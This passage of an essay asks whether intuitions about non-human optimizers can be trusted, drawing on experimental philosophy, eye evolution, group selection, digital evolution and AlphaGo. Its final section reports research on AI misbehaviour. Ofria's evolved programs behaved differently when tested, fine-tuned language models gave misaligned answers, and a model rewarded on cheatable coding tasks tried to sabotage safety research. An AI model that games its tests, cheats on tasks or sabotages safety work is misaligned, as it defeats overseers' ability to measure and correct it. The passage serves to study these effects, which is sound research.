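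Other experiments changed the order of the stories. In one story, Mr Truetemp has a device in his head that gives him accurate beliefs about the temperature, though he doesn't know it is there. In 2008, Stacey Swain and colleagues found that people were less willing to say he knew the temperature if they had just read about a clear case of knowledge. More recent experiments have not consistently reproduced this effect, even though the case is very strange. Knobe argues in a later paper, *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic Groups and Situations*, that the evidence now suggests intuitions are considerably stable in both respects.

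Knobe cited 30 studies with 12,696 participants for his argument about demographic groups. In *Demographic Differences in Philosophical Intuition*, Stich and Machery (2023) called his account "a radically misleading portrait" of the research. According to a passage quoted by the blogger Stephen Downes, they counted 90 studies that reported differences, with more than 75,000 participants. Knobe objected that many of those studies compared personalities or styles of thinking rather than cultures, ages or genders.

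They also disagree about which results are important. In *Difference and Robustness in the Patterns of Philosophical Intuition Across Demographic Groups*, Knobe accepts that groups differ in how strongly they hold some intuitions, but finds it more surprising that odd patterns recur across groups. Adults, for example, are more likely to call a side effect intentional if it is harmful than if it is helpful. In one study, researchers told children about a boy who brings home a frog without caring how his friend will feel. Most three-year-olds couldn't grasp that he didn't care. By four, when children began to understand this, they were already more inclined to say he upset her on purpose than to say he pleased her on purpose.

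But people can share an intuition and all be wrong. Knobe describes a study that asked some participants whether there *are* laws that the authorities keep secret from the people who must obey them, and others whether there *could be* such laws. People agreed more with the first claim than with the second, and researchers found the same pattern in seven countries, including Brazil, Poland and the United States. Whatever exists is possible, so taken literally, the second claim should get at least as much agreement as the first. Participants may have heard the second question as asking whether a secret rule would deserve to be called a law, but their answers still can't all be defended as they stand.

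An international survey finding that nearly everyone considers the paperclip maximizer absurd would therefore rule out some explanations, such as the influence of American films or one country's education system, but not errors that come from having a human mind. The individual answers might also be less firm than they looked. Knobe argues in *Conflicting Intuitions* that when a thought experiment produces powerful intuitions on both sides, the conflict is mainly within individual people. Someone may feel that a brilliant agent would see how pointless paperclips are, and also feel that a machine does whatever its makers set it to do. If so, a survey would record only the stronger of that person's two intuitions.

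### Unusual cases and separated features

The surveys led Machery (2017), in *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds*, to a narrower claim that matters more for unfamiliar agents. He thinks people are usually good at telling knowledge from ignorance or right from wrong, including when they read about events in a newspaper or a novel. But he argues that most philosophical cases have "disturbing properties" that prevent people from using these skills properly, and that philosophers should suspend judgement about a case unless they know it to be an exception. He admits that his account of these properties is speculative.

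Most obviously, the cases are unusual, so people have had little practice with anything like them. Philosophical cases also tend to separate features that normally go together. In ordinary life, people with true and well-supported beliefs usually got them in a reliable way, so a person can judge whether someone knows something without asking which of these features matters. Paul's belief about his wife has some of them but not others. Finally, irrelevant details can influence the answer.

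The same thing happens outside philosophy. When nearly every car had a noisy engine, pedestrians could tell by ear whether one was coming, and they didn't need to consider whether they were detecting its motion or its engine. A pedestrian who had safely crossed thousands of roads this way could then step out in front of an electric car, because listening had worked only while moving cars made engine noise.

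A brilliant agent with a trivial goal is unusual in Machery's sense, since nobody has met one with the abilities of a paperclip maximizer. The example also has a distracting detail, because paperclips are funny. Finally, it separates traits that go together in people. People who are very good at planning generally have several interests, get bored, care what some other people think, and can abandon a project that has come to seem pointless. Anyone who has known only such people can safely infer from someone's intelligence that they won't devote their life to making paperclips. But the success of that inference doesn't show whether skill at planning produces the other traits or merely accompanies them. The paperclip maximizer has the skill without the other traits, so the inference may not work for it.

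*The Reliability of Case Judgments*, an essay on the Brains Blog, makes a related point about "starter" concepts. A beginner's concept of a fish may include dolphins and leave out eels, but experience can correct it. A philosopher reasoning from the armchair has only starter beliefs to rely on. Most people's starter concept of an intelligent being comes from human beings and may include traits that intelligence doesn't require.

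Cappelen, in *Experimental Philosophy Without Intuitions*, denies that unusual cases are hard to judge. Everyone can imagine an orange elephant running, though nobody has seen one. Suppose a room contains two pink elephants, one orange and one grey, and seven more orange ones come in. We can work out that there are now eight orange elephants without any experience of such rooms. Machery had replied to an earlier version of the objection that the elephants' colour wasn't "germane" to the judgement. In the counting example it clearly is, and Cappelen complains that Machery never explains the word. He adds that Machery must think he can judge reliably which cases are unusual, though unusualness is supposed to make judgements unreliable.

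Hawke and Schoonen reply to Machery by splitting the hospital story into parts. Paul phoned a hospital about one woman and heard about another, so the call gave him no knowledge of his wife. People make judgements like that every day. If Ann asks Bob whether Carol eats meat, and he answers about a different Carol, Ann hasn't learned what the first Carol eats. The other part is that Paul's wife happened to be in another hospital, which makes his belief true but doesn't improve his source. Both parts are ordinary and easy to understand, so people can judge them separately and then combine the results.

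These replies work because the parts don't affect one another in ways that matter to the question. An elephant's colour has no effect on whether it counts as one elephant, and the wife's location doesn't change what Paul learned from the call. People can also easily judge the parts of the paperclip maximizer, since chess programs plan well and factory machines make paperclips all day. But judging the parts separately can't settle the dispute, which is about whether great intelligence would change a goal like that. Experience with people doesn't settle it either, because in people the features come together.

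This is a problem for both sides. Someone who finds it obvious that intelligence would leave the goal untouched is also judging an unfamiliar combination, so that judgement needs an argument too. *X-Phi within its Proper Bounds* (2024) argues that Machery's argument from unreliability either defeats itself or lacks support when its premises are made precise. But the more limited warning doesn't depend on his whole case. A rule learned where two things always occur together is weak evidence about what happens when one occurs without the other, as the electric car example shows.

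### Practice and feedback

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman, best known for documenting errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who had studied the skill of people such as fire commanders, spent several years trying to work out where they disagreed about intuition. They found less disagreement than they had expected. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they concluded that people can develop trustworthy intuitions only if the environment is regular enough for the available cues to indicate what will happen, and they have had enough practice, with feedback, to learn those cues.

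An environment can be regular even when individual outcomes are unpredictable. Poker players never know which card comes next, but the odds are stable and a player can learn them. Kahneman and Klein also warned that confidence is a poor sign of accuracy, since people who have learned nothing useful can feel as sure as people who have learned something useful. How vividly someone feels that a paperclip maximizer is impossible is therefore a poor guide to how far to trust the feeling.

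Chess meets both conditions unusually well. The rules never change, each game ends with a clear result, and a strong player has often seen the consequences of similar positions. Kahneman and Klein cite estimates that masters can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns. But they found that experts may be skilled at only some parts of their work and not notice where their skill ends. Kasparov was superb at judging chess positions, but he had little useful feedback to draw on when he predicted that no machine would ever beat him.

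Judgements about people fall in between. People who live with others get constant practice at guessing whether a remark will offend or a friend will want to leave a party, and they usually find out within minutes. Longer-term forecasts are much harder. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman watched groups of candidates tackle an obstacle course and predicted how well each would do in officer training. Reports from the training school showed that the predictions were almost worthless, but he and his colleagues continued to feel confident about each new candidate.

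Intuitions about superintelligent agents don't meet the condition about practice. The agents' behaviour might be quite regular, for instance if they reliably took the best means to their goals, but nobody has had the chance to learn which cues predict it. Engineers who work with existing AI systems do get feedback, and it may give them useful intuitions about somewhat more capable systems, but their skill with existing systems doesn't show how far those intuitions extend.

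Some of the practice people have may be misleading. Kahneman and Klein discuss an early-twentieth-century physician who seemed able to tell which hospital patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues, but he didn't wash his hands, so he was infecting them, and their illnesses appeared to confirm a skill he didn't have. Someone who has watched dozens of films about intelligent machines has also had a kind of practice, but scriptwriters chose the outcomes, so the viewer has mainly learned how scriptwriters portray machines.

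### Whether philosophers are better judges

Many philosophers have responded that the surveys were given to the wrong people. According to this *expertise defence*, years of studying difficult cases make a philosopher's intuitions more accurate than a beginner's. Physicists don't test a theory by polling passers-by, so perhaps philosophers need not worry about what untrained people say about knowledge.

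Machery argues that philosophers have real expertise, but no special expertise in judging cases. There is some direct evidence for this. In 2012, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave moral dilemmas in varying orders to professional philosophers and to people without philosophical training. The order influenced the philosophers' answers about as much as everyone else's. That counts against the idea that training protects people from irrelevant influences, at least in ethics, though philosophers could still be better at other tasks involving thought experiments.

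Philosophers may well be better at understanding the question. Students often find Gettier cases confusing at first, and Hawke and Schoonen cite evidence that people agree about them more readily when the structure of the story is clear. A trained philosopher is less likely to overlook that Paul's informant was talking about another woman. For the same reason, a philosopher may be quicker to notice when someone calls the paperclip maximizer impossible but has argued only that nobody would build one.

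Understanding the question does not provide the feedback that Kahneman and Klein require. A philosopher who gives an unusual answer in a seminar gets immediate feedback, but it comes from colleagues who learned their answers in similar seminars. Such feedback could make philosophers agree more without making them more accurate. A philosopher's confident judgment about how a superintelligence would behave therefore deserves extra weight only if the philosopher has knowledge or arguments that other people lack, and other people can then examine those directly.

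### How far a good record carries over

Irikefe believes that philosophers can meet the standard of extrapolative calibration. People have a good record with ordinary judgements, such as that somebody is sad or that an action was cruel, and he adds the theory that they use the same abilities to judge thought experiments. Timothy Williamson holds that people imagine the situation and reason about it as they would about any ordinary "what if", and Nagel thinks they work out the characters' mental states much as they would a friend's. If people do use the same abilities, their record with ordinary judgements is a reason to trust their judgements about thought experiments too.

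Irikefe limits this to what he calls *mundane* cases, meaning those that could easily happen given how the world is now. A mundane event can still be improbable, like winning a national lottery, which would take only a few balls falling differently. The hospital story is mundane. He excludes stories about people who split in two, or about a man who forms true beliefs because rays from space gave him a brain lesion. Even for mundane cases, he leaves the final decision about reliability to experiments.

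This seems a reasonable defence of ordinary intuitions, but it does little to support intuitions about a paperclip maximizer. Building one might not violate any law of nature, so it isn't as remote a possibility as a person who divides like an amoeba. But Irikefe trusts people's judgement in mundane cases partly because they involve the same biological processes as everyday life. An artificial agent may lack the processes that make one person a good model for another. So the theory that explains why mind-reading works on Paul is also a reason to doubt that it works on the maximizer. Hawke and Schoonen note that Williamson himself advises extra caution about "far-out" possibilities.

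Climenhaga, in *When are intuitions a good guide to reality?*, objects to judging all intuitions together and recommends asking, in effect, what likelihood ratio each one has. His example is a hotel with infinitely many guests. If one guest leaves, the number of guests stays the same, because the others can each move down a room and fill every room again. William Lane Craig considers this impossible and concludes that there are no actual infinities. His critics reply that it only seems impossible because everyone's experience is of finite collections, which do shrink when something leaves. If such a hotel would seem impossible to people even if it were possible, their reaction is poor evidence that it is impossible.

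Climenhaga's question has no single answer for the paperclip maximizer, because people can be unsure whether their record of judging claims about humans applies to it. The calculation can include that uncertainty. The judge in the earlier example finds 10% of true claims about people absurd, and 90% of false ones. For an unfamiliar agent, either the same rates hold, or the impression of absurdity is useless and arises for half of true claims and half of false ones. The table shows how the impression changes the probability of a claim that started at 20%, assuming that whether the same rates hold is independent of whether the claim is true.

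| Chance that the record carries over | Likelihood ratio of the impression | Probability of the claim afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.11 | 2.7% |
| 90% | 0.16 | 3.9% |
| 50% | 0.43 | 9.7% |
| 10% | 0.85 | 17.6% |

If someone's sense of absurdity is as likely as not to work on a new kind of agent, an impression that a claim is absurd halves the claim's probability. Doubts about the record therefore don't justify ignoring the impression, but they do rule out near certainty that the claim is false. Lowering its probability from 20% to 0.1%, for example, takes a likelihood ratio of about 1/250. To justify that, even someone whose sense of absurdity had never been wrong about people would need to be more than 99% sure that it works equally well on the new kind of agent.

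Nobody can be that sure of their intuitions about non-human agents without testing such intuitions outside the human case. We can't test them on superintelligent agents, but we can test them on natural selection and existing computer programs. Both are optimizing processes without a human mind, and people had expectations about both before they saw the results.

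## What intuition predicted about natural selection

Biologists have studied natural selection more closely than any other optimizing process without a mind, and people had firm opinions about what it could do long before anyone worked out the details. In two well-documented cases, many people were sure that natural selection could never produce an eye, and many biologists expected it to make animals limit their own breeding.

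### The eye

In *Natural Theology* (1802), the English clergyman William Paley imagined finding a watch on a heath. Its parts work together to show the time, so he concluded that someone had made it. He thought an eye proved a maker just as well as a telescope did, since both use lenses to form an image. He pointed out that fish have rounder lenses than land animals, as the optics of seeing under water require.

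This was an argument, not just an impression, but Paley took its main premise from ordinary experience. Every instrument he could trace to its origin had been designed by a person, just as every car the pedestrian had known was noisy.

Paley discussed an alternative to design, in which every possible kind of body had appeared over endless ages and the badly built ones had perished. Each surviving form would have had to appear complete, by luck. He rejected this idea, partly because nobody saw such experiments still going on. He didn't consider that small improvements might add up.

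Accumulating features one at a time takes far fewer tries than getting them all at once. Suppose an eye needs 20 features, and each has a one in ten chance of appearing on any try. All 20 will appear together about once in 100 billion billion tries. If they instead appear one after another and each one stays, the full set takes about 200 tries. This works only if each feature helps its owner before the later ones exist.

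In *On the Origin of Species* (1859), Charles Darwin wrote that the idea of natural selection forming the eye "seems, I freely confess, absurd in the highest possible degree". His answer follows almost immediately, but creationists who quote this line tend to leave it out, according to a University of Waikato blog. Darwin argued that natural selection could produce a complex eye if there was a series of eyes from very simple to very complex, each useful to the animal that had it, and if eyes varied slightly and offspring inherited the variations. The difficulty of believing this would then not count against the theory, even if it remained "insuperable by our imagination", a phrase quoted in *Exploring the Tempo of Eye Evolution through a Web Interface Application*.

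Darwin could rarely trace the eye through an animal's direct ancestors, so he looked for intermediate forms among its living relatives. Some had little more than a nerve coated with pigment, and others had much more elaborate eyes. Modern biologists can add many examples of simple eyes that are useful, which answers the old question of what use half an eye would be. A limpet's eye is an open cup that lets it sense roughly where light is coming from, and a nautilus sees through a pinhole with no lens.

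In 1860, Darwin told the American botanist Asa Gray that the eye still gave him "a cold shudder", but that when he thought of the known gradations, he reasoned that he ought to conquer it. In a later edition of the *Origin*, he added that people had also once relied on common sense to reject the claim that the Earth moves.

### How long an eye would take

A person can accept every intermediate stage in the evolution of the eye and still feel that the whole series would take far too long. In *A pessimistic estimate of the time required for an eye to evolve*, Nilsson and Pelger (1994) calculated how long it might take. They began with a flat patch of light-sensitive cells between a transparent protective layer and a layer of dark pigment. Such a patch can detect light but can't form an image. They then worked out how a series of small changes could keep increasing the spatial detail the eye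 could detect.

At first the patch improves most by sinking into a cup, because the rim shades some of the cells, which shows where the light is coming from. Once the cup is deep, narrowing its opening helps more than deepening it further. But a narrower opening also lets in less light, so narrowing eventually stops helping. From then on the eye improves by gaining a lens. Protein becomes denser in one part of the clear material that fills the cup, and that part bends light more strongly. The series ends with a round lens that focuses a sharp image on the light-sensitive cells, much as in a fish's eye.

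Nilsson and Pelger divided the route into changes of 1% in some length, width or protein density. Doubling a length takes about 70 such steps, and the whole route took 1,829. To turn steps into generations, they used a standard formula from animal and plant breeding:

proportional change per generation = heritability × selection intensity × coefficient of variation

Heritability is the share of the variation among individuals that comes from genetic differences, and they set it at 0.5. Selection intensity measures how strongly reproduction favours the better variants, and the coefficient of variation measures how much individuals differ relative to the average. They set both at 0.01, which they considered low. Multiplying the three numbers gives a change of 0.00005, or 0.005%, per generation. The number of generations, *n*, then follows from

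1.00005^*n* = 1.01^1829

which gives about 364,000. For a small animal that breeds once a year, that is less than half a million years. Animals have had eyes for more than 500 million years, so the whole process could have happened over a thousand times since the first known ones.

*River Out of Eden* and other popular accounts described Nilsson and Pelger's work as a computer simulation. *The Evolution of Complex Organs* corrects them, calling it a theoretical model. Nilsson and Pelger didn't simulate animals mutating and competing, but assumed that the population moved steadily along the route. The main criticism is of that assumption, because a real population can get stuck at a design that is better than all similar designs but worse than a more distant one. In an undergraduate physics thesis, *Approximating the Evolution Time of the Eye*, Rhodes (2007) examined this problem using programs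 that imitate random variation and selection. He concluded that calculations like Nilsson and Pelger's underestimate the time by at least a factor of five, and probably more.

A factor of five would raise the estimate to about 1.8 million generations, and a factor of 50 would raise it to about 18 million. At least for animals that breed every year, even 18 million generations is a short time compared with 500 million years. Rhodes gives no upper limit, so "pessimistic" may be the wrong word for the original estimate. But the error would have to be very large to make time a serious obstacle.

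*Exploring the Tempo of Eye Evolution* describes a web tool that lets people change the assumptions in Nilsson and Pelger's model. The paper reports preliminary analyses that support the original result, but mentions as a possible limitation that the model covers only geometry. Nilsson and Pelger took light-sensitive cells for granted and left out the nerves and brain that make use of an image. Someone could still argue that those were harder to evolve, but they would at least be naming a particular step that others could study.

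### Restraint for the good of the group

Animals often have fewer young than they could. In 1887, Phillips reported in the bird journal *The Auk* that a flicker, a kind of woodpecker, laid 71 eggs in 73 days while someone kept taking them from her nest. Flickers normally stop after fewer than ten. Since natural selection favours animals that leave more offspring, it seems odd that they stop so early.

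The zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards proposed in 1962 that selection between groups favours restraint in breeding, even though individuals that hold back leave fewer offspring. Sinervo (1997) sets out the reasoning in *Levels of Selection*. A group that breeds without limit exhausts its food supply and dies out. A group whose members hold back is more likely to survive, and if they inherit the tendency to hold back, that tendency will become more common as other groups disappear.

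Many biologists of the time thought similarly. Tooby (2012), in *Genic Selection and Adaptationism*, recalls that before the mid-1960s they credited natural selection with almost anything that seemed good for a group, a species or the balance of nature. He thinks such ideas are "highly attractive to our evolved intuitions". Pinker (2012), in *The False Allure of Group Selection*, agrees that group selection sounds reasonable but calls this an illusion. Both men criticize group selection, but its defenders would probably also accept that the idea appeals to people.

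The biologist George Williams and others replied that cheaters would ruin such a group. Suppose 90% of a group limit their breeding, the other 10% leave 1.5 times as many offspring, and the young inherit their parents' habits. After ten generations, more than 85% of the group will be breeding without restraint. Sinervo adds that individuals reproduce and die much faster than groups do, so cheating has time to spread before a group collapses.

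Restraint can survive this pressure if its benefits go mainly to other animals that show restraint. Yudkowsky gives the condition in Read the Sequences' *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*, an essay on the site that collects his early writing:

*C*/*B* < *F*_ST

*C* is what the restrained animal loses, *B* is what its neighbours gain, and *F*_ST is the average relatedness between an animal and the neighbours that benefit. If the neighbours gain five times what the restrained animal loses, relatedness has to exceed one fifth. He also reports a simulation in which altruism reduced an animal's fitness by 3% and all-altruist groups did twice as well as all-selfish ones. With 25 animals in a group, altruists and selfish animals both persisted. Doubling either the group size or the fitness loss eliminated the altruists.

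Biologists also found explanations for small families that didn't involve sacrifice. If a bird that lays five eggs can feed the chicks well enough for four to survive, and a bird that lays ten can keep only three alive, then the smaller clutch leaves more descendants. Such a bird isn't holding back for anyone else. As for predators, Yudkowsky writes that observation did more than mathematics to settle the dispute. They didn't restrain their breeding, and predator and prey populations often crashed. (He admits that he has forgotten which species the argument was about.)

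### Wade's flour beetles

The biologist Michael Wade created strong selection between groups of flour beetles in the laboratory. *Group selections among laboratory populations of Tribolium* (Wade 1976) describes the work, and *An Experimental Study of Group Selection* (Wade 1977) reports it at greater length. Wade kept many separate populations and counted the adults every 37 days. In one treatment he founded the next set of populations from those with the most adults, and in another from those with the fewest. In a control series he did not select between populations, so any selection came from differences among the beetles within each one.

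The selected populations responded within three or four generations, and at times they differed from the controls by more than 200%. Meanwhile, the average control population fell from over 200 adults to about 50 in nine intervals, which Wade attributed to selection among individuals. Selection for large groups was strong enough to overcome this effect. When he looked for the causes, he found changes in the beetles' egg production, speed of development, body weight and rate of cannibalism.

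The role of cannibalism is less clear than later accounts suggest. Yudkowsky writes that when Wade selected beetles for low numbers, the adults "adapted to cannibalize eggs and larvae, especially female larvae". The philosopher Joe Carlsmith says in *Deep atheism and AI risk* that he doesn't see this result in Wade's paper.

Wade's results support only part of Yudkowsky's account. On average, the populations selected for low numbers were no more cannibalistic than the controls, but they varied widely. Some were more cannibalistic, while others developed more slowly or laid fewer eggs. Wade explained that a population can stay small in many ways. Laying fewer eggs is close to what Wynne-Edwards had in mind, so the solution that Yudkowsky presents as a human fantasy seems to have appeared in some of the populations.

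Wade's experiment also selected populations for having few adults on a particular day, whereas Wynne-Edwards expected selection to favour groups that avoided exhausting their food. A population could meet Wade's criterion by eating its young, yet be no better at surviving a famine.

### Yudkowsky's diagnosis

Yudkowsky thinks the biologists went wrong before they considered any mechanism. In Read the Sequences' *Anthropomorphic Optimism*, he asks the reader to imagine a tribe that expects a food shortage. Somebody might suggest that each couple have only one child. It wouldn't occur to anyone to suggest that couples have as many children as possible and then eat one another's, because people search for solutions among things they might want to do. Natural selection has no human preferences, so if animals that eat their rivals' young leave more descendants than animals that hold back, cannibalism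 will spread.

Yudkowsky uses the term *anthropomorphic optimism* for ranking possible outcomes by one's own preferences and then predicting one from near the top. A biologist who said "I would restrain the foxes, so evolution will restrain them" would be making an obvious mistake. He thinks the biologists made the same mistake less obviously. They began with a pleasing picture of foxes and rabbits in balance, then looked for an evolutionary reason to expect it. They found one in group selection, and because they already had the answer they wanted, they didn't ask what else group selection might produce.

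This would explain why the biologists didn't predict cannibalism, but they also had observations to explain, such as birds that stop laying long before they have to. A theory that accounts for this isn't wishful merely because its conclusion is pleasant. Wynne-Edwards's mistake was largely quantitative. He thought selection between groups was strong enough to overcome selection within them, and someone could believe that without wanting the conclusion to be true. Yudkowsky also claims to know the order in which the ideas came to the biologists, but he offers no letters or notebooks as evidence.

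Their solutions were not always kind either. In the theories Tooby describes, weaker animals gave up food and mates to stronger ones for the good of the species. The anthropologist Marvin Harris argued that warfare and male supremacy had spread among human groups as a form of population control. These theories look more like the work of somebody managing a population from outside. Yudkowsky's essay on group selection offers a comparison that fits this evidence better than the one with the tribe. He compares the biologists to a person with a toy ecology, like a model railway, who is annoyed when the foxes eat all the rabbits and adjusts the foxes until everything stays in balance.

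### Where group selection does occur

*Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection*, published by Prosocial World and written by the biologist David Sloan Wilson, a leading advocate of group selection, describes experiments by the animal breeder William Muir. Muir kept hens in groups in cages and tried two ways of breeding them to lay more eggs. When he bred from the best layer in each cage, egg production fell, because many of the best layers had succeeded by attacking their neighbours. After six generations, the hens plucked and killed one another. When he bred from all the hens in the most productive cages, production rose by 160% over the same period.

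Most people would probably have expected breeding from the best layers to work. *Experimental studies of group selection*, a review, reports another surprising result: selecting individual plants for large leaves produced plants with smaller ones. The review found a response to group selection in every experiment it covered, often as strong as the response to individual selection. But the experimenters controlled how the groups formed, so their results don't show how often such conditions occur in nature. Lecture notes from the University of Utah say that most biologists doubt group selection is important in nature, because groups usually differ less than individuals do and migration reduces the differences further.

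House mice provided the best-known case from the wild. Males with one copy of a gene variant called the *t*-allele pass it to 85–95% of their sperm instead of the usual half, so it spreads quickly, but males with two copies are sterile. Sinervo reports that the geneticist Richard Lewontin expected the variant to reach a frequency of 0.70 and observed 0.36. Lewontin's explanation was that mice live in small groups with perhaps two breeding males, and if both are sterile, the group dies out along with its many copies of the *t*-allele. Later evidence goes against this explanation. According to *ch21 Notes*, which accompany a textbook on evolution, Ardlie and Silver found in 1998 that the variant was rarer in large, lasting populations than in small groups.

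Something like Wynne-Edwards's restraint may occur in parasites. Tooby, though a critic, accepts that when new hosts are hard to find, deadly strains tend to kill their hosts before spreading, so milder strains become more common. He adds that one could equally treat all the parasites in a host as a single individual. Much of the remaining dispute is also about description, because many biologists now regard group selection and selection through relatives as two ways of describing the same process.

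The early theorists were right that selection between groups can happen and can sometimes favour restraint. But they wrongly expected such restraint throughout the animal kingdom, among animals that weren't close relatives, without checking whether the conditions for it were met.

### Why two cases give no error rate

The eye and the restrained predator are famous examples largely because people's intuitions about them were wrong. True and false claims about natural selection can each sound either absurd or reasonable.

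| | Sounds absurd | Sounds reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| True | Natural selection produced the eye | Hawks evolved sharp sight because it helps them catch prey |
| False | Rabbits evolved a good flavour for the benefit of foxes | Predators generally limit their breeding for the good of the group |

Intuition gives the right answer about the hawks and the rabbits, and there must be thousands of similar claims that nobody has written down. The two famous failures show only that intuition can err in both directions. Calculating the likelihood ratio of an impression of absurdity would require a fair sample of claims that seem absurd and claims that seem plausible, with both true and false ones in each group.

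These cases also show that biologists corrected the errors by studying the specific process involved. Darwin broke the evolution of the eye into steps and looked for animals at each one, and Nilsson and Pelger quantified the steps. Williams and his allies asked what would happen to a single cheater in a group whose other members showed restraint, and other biologists checked what animals actually did. Distrusting intuition in general would not have helped anyone distinguish the case of the eye from that of the flavour of rabbits.

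Results about natural selection don't automatically apply to artificial agents, because an agent that plans can accept a loss now for a later gain, which natural selection can't do.

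## What intuition predicted about artificial optimizers

Researchers who build an optimizing process choose its criterion, so they usually have some idea of what it will produce, and they soon find out whether they were right. Computer programs are therefore useful for testing expectations about non-human optimizers. Some of these programs also plan ahead.

### Two historical cases

In *digital evolution*, a program generates many candidate designs, scores them, copies the best ones with small random changes, and repeats this for many generations. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), by Joel Lehman and colleagues, collects researchers' stories about results they hadn't expected.

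In the early 1990s, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of jointed blocks. He wanted them to travel over land, so he scored them by their average speed during a short trial. He hoped for limbs or a snake-like wriggle, but got tall, rigid towers that fell over. If a tower's base doesn't slip, its centre lands half the tower's height away from where it started, so a tower twice as tall moves twice as far. Growing taller also doesn't require several joints to move in the right order, as walking does. Sims fixed this by giving the creatures time to collapse before scoring began.

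The prediction that the fastest creature will be a tower that topples sounds absurd to someone picturing animals, but less so to someone who asks only what would score well.

Another story comes from Charles Ofria, who worked with small programs that copy themselves. For one experiment, he wanted to stop them from evolving to copy faster. His software tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it copied faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed level for a while and then began to rise again. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. Mutants that stopped copying when they received those inputs escaped deletion and then copied quickly in the main population.

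Ofria changed the test inputs to match the ordinary ones, but copying speeds still rose. Certain tasks sped up a program's copying, and the successful programs now performed them only some of the time. A program that did so half the time had an even chance of passing the test. Ofria finally stopped the increase by tracking speeds in the main population and removing any program that copied itself faster than its ancestors.

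Ofria's deletions acted as a selection criterion, favouring any mutation that lowered a program's measured speed without lowering its real speed. A few lines of code could therefore evolve to behave differently during the test, though none of these programs represented the test or Ofria. This may sound ridiculous because a person who behaves differently during an inspection normally has a plan.

Unlike these programs, DeepMind's AlphaGo planned ahead, choosing its moves by combining neural networks with a search through possible continuations. In March 2016 it played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above one of Lee's. Players usually avoided this because it seemed to give the opponent too much territory along the side. Michael Redmond, a professional of the highest rank commentating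 in English, called it "a very strange move", and his co-commentator Chris Garlock thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and many professionals came to admire the move.

DeepMind's David Silver later reported that AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing there at about one in ten thousand. The commentators were therefore right that a strong human player would hardly ever make the move, but wrong to treat this as a sign that the move was bad. AlphaGo's search had evaluated possible continuations and rated the move highly anyway.

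Winning a game doesn't prove that any single move was good. In game four, AlphaGo responded to an unexpected move by Lee with a series of moves that looked like blunders to the commentators. The commentators were right, and Lee won, but far fewer people remember those moves than remember move 37 of game two.

Lee also predicted before the match that he would win 5–0 or perhaps 4–1. He lost 4–1. He had studied the games in which AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five months earlier, but the program had improved a great deal since then. He may have misjudged how fast it was improving rather than how a machine would play.

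### A result that surveyed researchers did not expect

Hindsight can distort stories told afterwards, so forecasts recorded beforehand are more useful. Such forecasts exist for *emergent misalignment*, in which a language model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in unrelated ways. Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported this in February 2025. They took GPT-4o, an OpenAI model already trained to be helpful, and fine-tuned it (trained it a little further) on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw.

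The team then asked the model open-ended questions that had nothing to do with code. It sometimes listed leading Nazis when asked which people from history it would invite to dinner, and it sometimes suggested something dangerous to a bored user. Evans gave the main figures in a 2025 interview on the podcast AXRP.

| Model and questions | Share of misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Original GPT-4o | Almost none in thousands of answers |
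| Fine-tuned on similar requests answered with secure code | 1–2% at most |
| Fine-tuned on insecure code, questions the team had registered in advance | 6% |
| Fine-tuned on insecure code, eight selected questions | 20% |

The 6% is the fairer measure of how widely the behaviour spread, because the bad answers were concentrated in the eight selected questions.

Before publishing, the team surveyed other researchers, according to its announcement. Respondents judged how surprising each item on a long list of possible experimental results would be, without knowing that the list included the real results. They found the real results highly surprising, especially the praise of Hitler and the hostility to humans. Evans told 80,000 Hours in a 2026 interview that he also knew of no theory or argument that had predicted this kind of spread.

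Evans told AXRP that his team discovered emergent misalignment by accident while testing whether models could describe their own behaviour. A model trained on insecure code rated its own alignment low, so Betley asked it unrelated questions, and some of its answers were misaligned. Evans at first suspected that the training had simply damaged the model and made its answers random. The team therefore compared it with a model trained on secure code and tested its general knowledge, which had declined only slightly. After these checks, the oddness of the result was a much weaker reason to doubt it.

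The survey avoids hindsight, but it doesn't provide an error rate. Evans calls it "a little survey" and gave no figures for it in the interview. People can also be surprised without having judged badly. If an experiment has twenty possible results, each with a 5% chance, a sensible forecaster will consider each one unlikely, including the one that occurs. The survey would count more clearly against the researchers' intuitions if they had found the real results more surprising than false ones. The result had also surprised the team itself, which gave it a reason to ask about this experiment in particular.

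Later experiments produced the same effect in other models and with training data other than insecure code. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a follow-up from June 2025, describes new training sets that produced 40% misaligned answers while 99% of answers remained coherent, compared with the 6% and 69% it reports for the earlier work. The effect also appeared in a model with only half a billion parameters, very small by current standards. Evans, in a talk also titled *Emergent Misalignment*, reported that the effect was stronger in GPT-4.1 and persisted in models that reason step by step. Researchers at Anthropic then used a method closer to ordinary training, rewarding a model for completing coding tasks, some of which it could cheat on. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to behave badly elsewhere, including trying to sabotage safety research.

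The size of the effect is still in dispute. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* argues that the usual scoring method exaggerates it, because the method makes even harmless training data seem to cause some misalignment. Other critics object that the most striking percentages come from selected questions, and that 6% is not much. The scoring therefore affects how wrong a prediction of "no general change" looks. But the original model gave almost no misaligned answers, so even 6% is a real change if the scoring is sound.

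Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* that researchers don't understand language models well enough to foresee what fine-tuning will do. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, recorded a model's internal activity as it read the test questions before the harmful fine-tuning, and used the recordings to partly predict how misaligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. Some of the information needed for a better forecast was therefore available in advance, but researchers had to measure it because nobody had intuited it.

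### How well experts predict experiments

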